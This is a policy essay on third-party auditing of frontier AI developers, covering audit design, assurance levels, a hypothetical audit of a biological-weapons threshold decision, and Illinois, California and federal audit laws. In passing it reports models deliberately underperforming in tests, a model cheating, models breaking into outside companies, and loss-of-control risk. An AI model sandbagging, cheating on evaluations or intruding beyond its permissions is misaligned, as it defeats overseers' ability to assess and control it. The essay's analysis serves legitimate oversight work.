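*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor may clear the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. They may test a setup that the company changes the next week by adding a tool or loosening a filter. They may find that a model refuses harmful requests in a chat, although it can do harm when other software lets it take many steps by itself. Or they may find the public product well defended while the training systems and model weights are exposed. A company that sets the audit's scope can cause any of these errors without lying, and often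 without meaning to.

Choosing when reviews happen helps a company in a similar way. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company free to schedule its own reviews may hold them only when it expects to do well.

Voluntary audits also miss the companies that don't volunteer. The embedded assessments agreed in October and November cover two developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public stays exposed to the weakest companies. This is probably the best argument for mandatory audits, since the public has most reason to worry about companies that would never invite an auditor.

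Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's audit law in the state's House of Representatives, argued more broadly for regulation when the governor signed it. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that governments responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards" rather than by banning them or leaving them alone. That supports some form of regulation, but it doesn't show that audits are the right one.

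An audit law need not name tests that would soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

The two most detailed designs for such audits come from researchers who did not call for a general legal duty to undergo them. Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, though they think their analysis may also apply to mandatory ones. Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations, which rely on government purchasing, insurance, accreditation and a body to oversee auditors. Several of the researchers work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might carry out the audits, so they have experience of the work but also stand to benefit from demand for it.

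### Six choices in a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues consider only whether a company follows its own safety framework. They ask six questions about how to design a review and give three answers to each, from the cheapest to the most thorough. The "Big Four" in their answers are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
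| **Who reviews?** | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| **What do they see?** | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also process documents, internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, test results, system logs and models |
| **How do they assess compliance?** | Grade each commitment as written | Check a short list of specific controls | Check a detailed set of controls |
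| **What do outsiders learn?** | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result; governments and major customers get a summary | The public gets a summary; governments and major customers get detailed results |
| **What happens after a bad result?** | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
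| **When?** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The choice of evidence limits what an audit can establish. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to provide and reveal little confidential information, but they describe how the company intends to work. To check whether staff followed the procedure, a reviewer needs to see their records and interview them.

The third question most directly concerns reliability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe, and a commitment to keep one accurate after release is hard to grade. Homewood and colleagues would break this commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no: two named people monitor the safety case, staff review the threats every quarter, and the team meets after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Two reviewers are more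 likely to agree about whether a meeting took place than about whether a document is accurate. But a team can hold every meeting and still miss a flaw in its safety case, so a long list of controls can make a review more reliable without making it more valid.

A voluntary design is weakest on the fifth question. The company decides in advance which areas are key and which actions it would delay, and it may act only on the findings it agrees with. A legal duty could take these decisions away from the company, but a legislature would then have to say who makes them.

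Annual reviews may also be too slow. A company may rewrite its framework several times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, so an annual reviewer would first have to work out which version applied to each decision. A review before each major release would catch mistakes while the company could still correct them, but Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist it because it might delay the release.

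They think leading companies could manage either of the first two approaches in a first review. The minimalist approach would be nearly worthless as a legal requirement, because the public would learn only that an accounting firm had read some documents. A legislature would need to require at least the middle approach.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start instead from readers' need to know how much confidence an audit can support. Their AI Assurance Levels rise from AAL-1 to AAL-4 as the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

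| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an ordinary software interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
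| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety communications; power to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Collusion by several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
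| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, meaning one whose models are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. One test they suggest for a leading company is whether, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

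Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain.

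The scale makes it harder for a company to present a light check as a thorough one. An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed it followed its release procedure. A press release could describe both as "independently audited".

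Both levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now depend on the company's honesty. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A law requiring AAL-2 would therefore be better at catching carelessness and wishful thinking than at catching fraud.

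A high level also doesn't show whether the auditor asked a good question. An auditor given years of unrestricted access could establish with great confidence that a company had followed a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by asking auditors both to verify the company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

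### Auditing one threshold decision

The example below is an imaginary audit of Anthropic's June 2026 decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The facts about the model come from Anthropic's system card, and most of the audit methods are ones Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2.

The auditor first writes down the exact claim that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, cannot substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The auditor has to specify the policy version as well as the model version, because Anthropic had recently changed the threshold's wording. A careful auditor would also test the decision against the earlier wording and, before testing, record which results would count against the claim, so that they cannot adjust their criteria afterward.

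Next the auditor asks for the evidence behind the system card, including every run of the RNA design task, the transcripts and mark sheets from the crop-disease exercise, the settings used in each test, and the internal comments on the draft decision. The request should also cover tests that Anthropic ran but did not report, since a selection of true results can mislead. The auditor compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested and released models to confirm that they are the same model. If the company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should infer that it is unfavorable to the company, as financial auditors do.

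The auditor can easily repeat some of the tests, for example by running the RNA task another eight times to see whether the average still beats the 75th percentile of the human scores. Repeating the crop exercise would take new teams and a lot of money, but new graders could mark the original six plans without knowing which team wrote each one. If they ranked the teams differently, Anthropic's strongest single signal for CB-2 would look much weaker.

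The auditor would then check how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic had attributed one low virology score to short answers that skipped steps. The auditor would look for similar causes behind the two weaknesses that counted most against CB-2, the model's lack of new ideas and its habit of going along with flawed plans. A second copy of the model, told to criticise every plan, might catch the flaws, or further training might make the model less agreeable. If such an inexpensive change removed a weakness, Anthropic could no longer treat it as a limit on what an attacker could do. The auditor would also examine the model's internals for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

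The auditor would read the documents first, to know what to ask, and then speak separately to the experts who drafted the findings, the colleagues who criticised the draft, and the Responsible Scaling Officer who made the final decision. Useful questions include what evidence would have changed the decision, whether anybody disagreed, whether a release date was already set, and why the threshold changed in May. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation, and they recommend private interviews and anonymous surveys. That fear is understandable after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

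Testing the written reasoning is the hardest part. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team, which might include scientists able to spot a bad plan even if the model does not. The model's poor critical judgement would then matter less than Anthropic supposed. However, the five teams that used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario all left critical gaps. The auditor would ask how closely those teams resembled the one in the threshold, in their skills and the time they had.

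The auditor could also measure reliability directly by giving the complete file, without Anthropic's conclusion, to a second panel of qualified people and asking them whether the model had crossed the threshold. If half the panel said it had, the decision would depend on who made it.

Before issuing an opinion, the auditor shows the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and records any objections. The auditor might then conclude, with moderate assurance, that Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable on the evidence. The opinion would list its limits: nobody tested the model's designs in a laboratory, the crop exercise involved only six teams, and the auditor read only a sample of the transcripts and assumed that Anthropic had hidden nothing. The opinion would lapse if Anthropic retrained the model or connected it to powerful new tools.

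An auditor must also be free to report that the evidence is inconclusive. If a framework requires stronger safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a capability, that report would have the same effect as a finding that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

### When compliance and adequacy come apart

A compliance reviewer could check the same file much faster. If the records showed that Anthropic's staff had followed the sign-off procedure, the decision would pass.

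An adequacy reviewer might fail it after finding that a second panel was evenly split, or that six teams were too few to support a conclusion either way. The reviewer would also consider that, given the risk of theft Anthropic acknowledged, a wrong "no" could let hostile actors obtain a weapons-capable model. They could reasonably demand stronger evidence for a "no" than Anthropic's policy requires.

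A compliance review would have checked only whether Anthropic produced its February report on automated research and whether the right people approved it, so it would not have led to METR's criticism of the report.

Adequacy reviews are harder to write into law, however. A compliance reviewer compares conduct with a text, but an adequacy reviewer needs a separate standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet exist for frontier AI. Without them, a company that failed its audit could fairly complain that another auditor would have passed it. That complaint is stronger when failure carries a legal penalty, which may be why the first law to require audits has auditors check mainly for compliance.

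### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It passed with bipartisan support, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois is the first state to also require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

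The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

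From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must regularly send the state emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use.

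The annual audit begins on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with all of these duties, including whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it. The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe the methods and information they used and list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the results.

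The Act has only a few rules about who may do the work:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.
- The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

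These rules are less strict than the ones Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-2, which include waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Under the Act, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement with a troubled record in other industries.

The access rules are stronger. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could work under these limits, but a ban on notes would make it hard to show later how they reached their opinion.

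Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, but its publication rules do not require the company to give the state an unredacted report. The state may therefore know little more than the public about the evidence behind a threshold decision.

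Only the attorney general can sue for breaches. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether the company skips the audit or fails to follow the framework. A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A bad audit does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model. A large developer may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

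Illinois thus sets the basic scope and yearly timetable, but lets the company choose the auditor and most of the standard's content. Since breaking a commitment can now lead to a fine, companies have a new reason to write commitments that are hard to break. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can become a box-ticking exercise if commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of conduct. The Act requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, but does not require the justification to be a good one.

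One provision might bring auditors closer to assessing adequacy. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section may therefore have to ask whether a company was reasonable in saying that a model fell short of a threshold. Auditors and courts could read the provision much more narrowly, and nobody will know until the first audits begin.

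### Whether anyone is qualified to do it

The most practical objection is that no profession of frontier AI auditors exists. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and found none with all the necessary skills. The Big Four know how to run a compliance review and protect secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge, but had never conducted a compliance review when the comparison appeared in 2025. Specialist AI audit firms mostly examine products built on other companies' models and have limited experience of tight security. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses and gathering evidence, but are unlikely to know how to evaluate an advanced model.

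If a law requires audits before there are enough competent auditors to do them, companies may buy inadequate audits. That could be worse than no audit, because an auditor's signed opinion reassures people more than a company's own statement does.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a Big Four firm could lead the review and bring in an evaluation firm for the technical work, as accounting firms already do with specialists in other fields. The Illinois law allows this, since an auditor can qualify through experience of contracting with technical experts. Large accounting firms have also taken on new audit duties before, such as checking online platforms' compliance with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits.

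Supporters also note that legal oversight has often begun before its methods were mature. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States made some aviation certification mandatory in 1926, with the support of industry leaders who thought that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. The government tightened those standards substantially after a 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon. It began requiring approval of new drugs before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it added further requirements, including proof that a drug works, after the thalidomide disaster. If legislators had waited for finished standards in either case, they might have waited decades.

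These examples support starting early, but they are weaker evidence that private auditors will become competent once the law requires audits, because government was central to approving both aircraft and drugs. Financial auditing is a closer comparison, and it is less encouraging. Private auditors were well established when Enron collapsed, but they failed to protect investors. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors' work and discipline those who fell short.

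Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with an accreditation scheme, before weak auditing becomes normal. Illinois gave the industry about eighteen months from the signing of the law to the first audits, and the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI may provide some of the missing experience. But the legislature did not create a body to license auditors or inspect their work, so each company will be the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

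## The case for government-licensed private verifiers

Illinois will require audits, but no one will decide who is fit to carry them out. Supporters of licensed verifiers want the government to decide, by licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) and revoking the licences of those that do the job badly.

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out this idea, which they called regulatory markets, in 2023 and have recently updated it. The government sets the outcome, such as a limit on the risk of catastrophe. Licensed private regulators compete to check that companies achieve it, using their own methods, and a regulator that fails to secure the outcome can lose its licence. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that Hadfield and Clark would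 also let the private regulator penalise a company, whereas an ordinary auditor can only report.

### Why the verifiers would be private

Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to grade themselves. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the federal bill for staying flexible by leaving detailed technical standards out of the law.

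Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) that most people who understand the safety of advanced models work for the companies that build them. They argue that a legal requirement for verification would create steady paid work outside those companies and draw in engineers, security researchers and auditors. They also cite this summer's incidents. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and no independent institution would have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet.

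That example supports outside checking more than it supports private checking. So does Freedman and Hadfield's comparison with aircraft and medicines, since government agencies approve both. The case for private verifiers therefore depends on their being faster than an agency and better at hiring. This is plausible for AI, where METR and Apollo Research already do such work, but Freedman and Hadfield do not show it.

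In Fathom's basic model, companies opt in to verification. A company that passes gets a signal that customers trust and a clearer legal position if someone sues. It may also find insurance easier to buy, since insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment to use when pricing catastrophic AI risk. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of this kind in May 2026, a month after Virginia ordered a study.

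Fathom wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and would keep the opt-in system for ordinary harms to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the opt-in part better than the compulsory part. This is a large concession, because safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

### California's two laws

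Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. By then, its incentive for companies had shrunk considerably. In March 2025, the bill gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a civil claim over such harm.

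A legal summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the phrase unclear. The provision depends only on whether someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law, not on the result or on whether the auditor was a designated IVO. A company could therefore cite an audit that went badly, although the injured person's lawyers would presumably raise the findings.

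The weaker incentive will attract fewer companies, but it also makes the system safer. Immunity would have made a certificate so valuable that companies would have had a strong incentive to look for the verifier most likely to grant one.

The rest of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concerns the verifiers. California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. Applicants describe their qualifications and proposed metrics and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and independence. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of factors such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. BSA, a software trade association,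 complained that the law sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

SB 813 leaves out the first part of a regulatory market, since it sets no level of safety for a model to reach. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead has working groups help the agency identify standards. It also expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier.

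AB 1405, signed the same day, covers a wider group of auditors and is compulsory for them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A study like METR's of the pace of research at Anthropic might well fall outside that definition.

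Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would be likely to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months. The limits on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill progressed. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after signing the report.

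The report itself must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with supporting documents;
- steps to correct any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit;
- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law.

The auditor gives this report to the company and keeps a copy, with the supporting documents, for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants in good standing are exempt from some rules because their own licensing board oversees them.

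### The governor's order and the experts' advice

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to bring them into effect sooner. The criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary gives two dates for the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. December is more likely to be right, because it appears in Mondaq's list of deadlines and in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), which gives the May date only for the verifiers' criteria.

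The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on whether to go further, for instance by placing verifiers inside AI companies or requiring verifiers to check the safety documents that companies file with the state. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Under the recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

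CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to license verifiers, revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or technical expertise, and consider assigning verifiers to companies. These proposals would supply most of what SB 813 lacks, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts, and its members could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Hadfield was one of the four experts, so their support for licensing does not independently confirm her idea.

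### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most complete proposal for a regulatory market is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. A company with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to undergo a yearly compliance audit, on terms similar to those in Illinois. A company with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier for a continuing adequacy review.

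The verifier must decide whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The standard applies to internal use of a model as well as its release.

This definition gives verifiers an outcome to check, but checking it is hard. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives through better medicine but might cause a disaster that killed ten million people. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but fail if the chance were 1 in 500, an expected loss of 20,000. Verifiers could not reliably distinguish those two probabilities using the evidence Anthropic assembled on Mythos 5 and biological weapons, so competent verifiers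 could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and each defend their answer.

The verifier must also decide how to compare different kinds of benefit and harm, which is a political question. Freedman has argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices of politics. Scholl calls this fanciful, and points out that good evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics. The FRONTIER Act's test makes it even harder to separate facts from politics, because a private firm would have to make part of the political choice.

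A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its procedure for correcting deficiencies, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

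Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not withhold bad news. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report the change within a week. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

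A company that refused to hire a verifier, denied it access or missed a report would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison. But the bill sets no specific penalty for ignoring a verifier's advice after a bad assessment. The Under Secretary's regulations are supposed to specify when corrective action is mandatory. Unless they prevented it, a company could release a model that its verifier considered inadequately protected, as long as the danger was not imminent.

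The government may not be able to license verifiers well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary many duties but creates the post only through a single definition. The only fees the bill authorises would pay for a register of developers. An office without money or technical staff would struggle to judge whether a verifier's plan was adequate, and might rely on the applicants to explain it.

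The bill would also stop states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive, since they regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them, but the compulsory verification that Newsom's experts recommend probably would not.

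OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company backed the bill's requirement for independent assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. This was the company's first support for a federal audit mandate, and it went further than OpenAI's proposals of a few months earlier. According to Fathom, companies would have hired their own auditors under those proposals, without government licensing.

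LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It was already there in September, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

Scholl objects that a market rewards verifiers for pleasing the companies that hire them. A strict verifier loses the client at once, while the penalty for leniency may come years later and be too small to matter. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that couldn't get the top credit rating for a loan package from one agency could go to another. Verifiers would learn to apply the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible.

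In some markets the customer prevents this. Somebody buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because they could lose the building. Scholl thinks buyers of AI would often prefer a light check that let developers concentrate on useful features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Fathom most needs to answer this part of his argument. Insurers could demand strict checks, since they would have to pay claims, but Freedman and Hadfield expect the insurance market to develop only after verification exists.

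Evaluators already face some pressure to be lenient, even without competing for fees. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, yet Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assembly member behind AB 1405, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

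The laws and proposals contain different protections against this:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | California experts' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of a verifier or auditor** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for the largest companies | Compulsory |
| **Loss of licence** | Agency may suspend or end designation | Agency may remove an auditor from the register | Government must revoke on listed grounds | State could revoke |
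| **Government backchecks** | None specified | Investigation of alleged violations | Government may order a repeat assessment and see the unredacted file | – |
| **Assignment by government** | No | No | No | State should consider it |
| **Liability** | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer | No new liability specified; referral to the attorney general | Verifiers immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe | – |

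The threat of losing a licence deters bad work only if the government can detect it. Catastrophes are rare, so years could pass before one exposed a lenient verifier. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers. Scholl says governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem well. If a model falls below the acceptable level, the verifier loses its licence unless it identified the failure, recommended an adequate remedy, and can show that the company's inaction was to blame. A verifier that kept quiet to please a client would risk its whole business. Verifiers might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful, but leniency would be worse. SB 813 has no equivalent rule. Its grounds for suspension concern the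 verifier's conduct and records, so a verifier could avoid suspension while passing models that turned out to be dangerous.

Backchecks would make that threat more credible, since they could expose a bad assessment before anybody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. It does not require a different verifier or set a minimum number of checks, so an underfunded office might order none. Under SB 813, verifiers send the state a yearly account of their methods, funding and governance, but not the assessments. AB 1405 does require auditors to keep the documents, so investigators can examine them if someone complains.

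The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from most liability, even though the usual reason for making verifiers liable is to make them pay for their own mistakes. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Even then, a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small evaluation firm could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster. But the Act goes well beyond capping damages, and a merely careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

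Having the government assign verifiers addresses Scholl's concern most directly, because a company that doesn't choose its verifier can't shop for a lenient one. It would also help with the pressure Saurous described, if the company had to admit whoever the government sent. Paying verifiers from a common fund, which Anthropic has endorsed, would address the problem of companies paying their own verifiers, but each company would still control access. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment, central payment and backchecks.

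Scholl replies that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers better than a government office. He is right about purely random assignment, under which good and bad verifiers would get the same amount of work. But the government could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when somebody else repeated the assessment. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, and they would have to satisfy the government rather than the AI company.

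## The case for common reporting formats

A government that wants to reward verifiers whose findings hold up needs a record of what each verifier did, so that others can repeat the work. Readers need the same kind of record to check an AI company's own tests. Supporters of common reporting formats argue that as long as each company runs different tests and describes them in its own way, outsiders cannot compare two models, repeat a result or notice what a company has left out.

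Small choices in method can make a comparison unreliable, as METR found when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. If two companies counted cheating differently and neither disclosed how, readers could not tell from the figures which model was more capable.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give an example from biology in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. To test its o3 model, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test, but made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a reader needs to know exactly what OpenAI changed. McCaslin and colleagues also criticise reports that claim a model beats the human average without explaining how expert the humans were.

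### STREAM's 28 criteria

Their remedy is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A grader awards one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion that applies. These are the main requirements that bear on a threshold decision:

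| | Minimum, for half a point | Further detail, for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| **Test design** | Number of questions; form of the answers; who wrote the answer key | How the company chose any subset of questions; unusual scoring rules; checks on the answer key |
| **Effort to draw out capabilities** | Model version; active safeguards; prompting methods and tools | Prompt design; data used for any fine-tuning; limits on time and computing; how hard testers tried to get round the safeguards |
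| **Human baseline** | Number of people, qualifications and scores; time and resources they had | How the company recruited and motivated them; uncertainty in their scores; differences between their test and the model's |
| **Uncertainty** | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of times the company ran the test |
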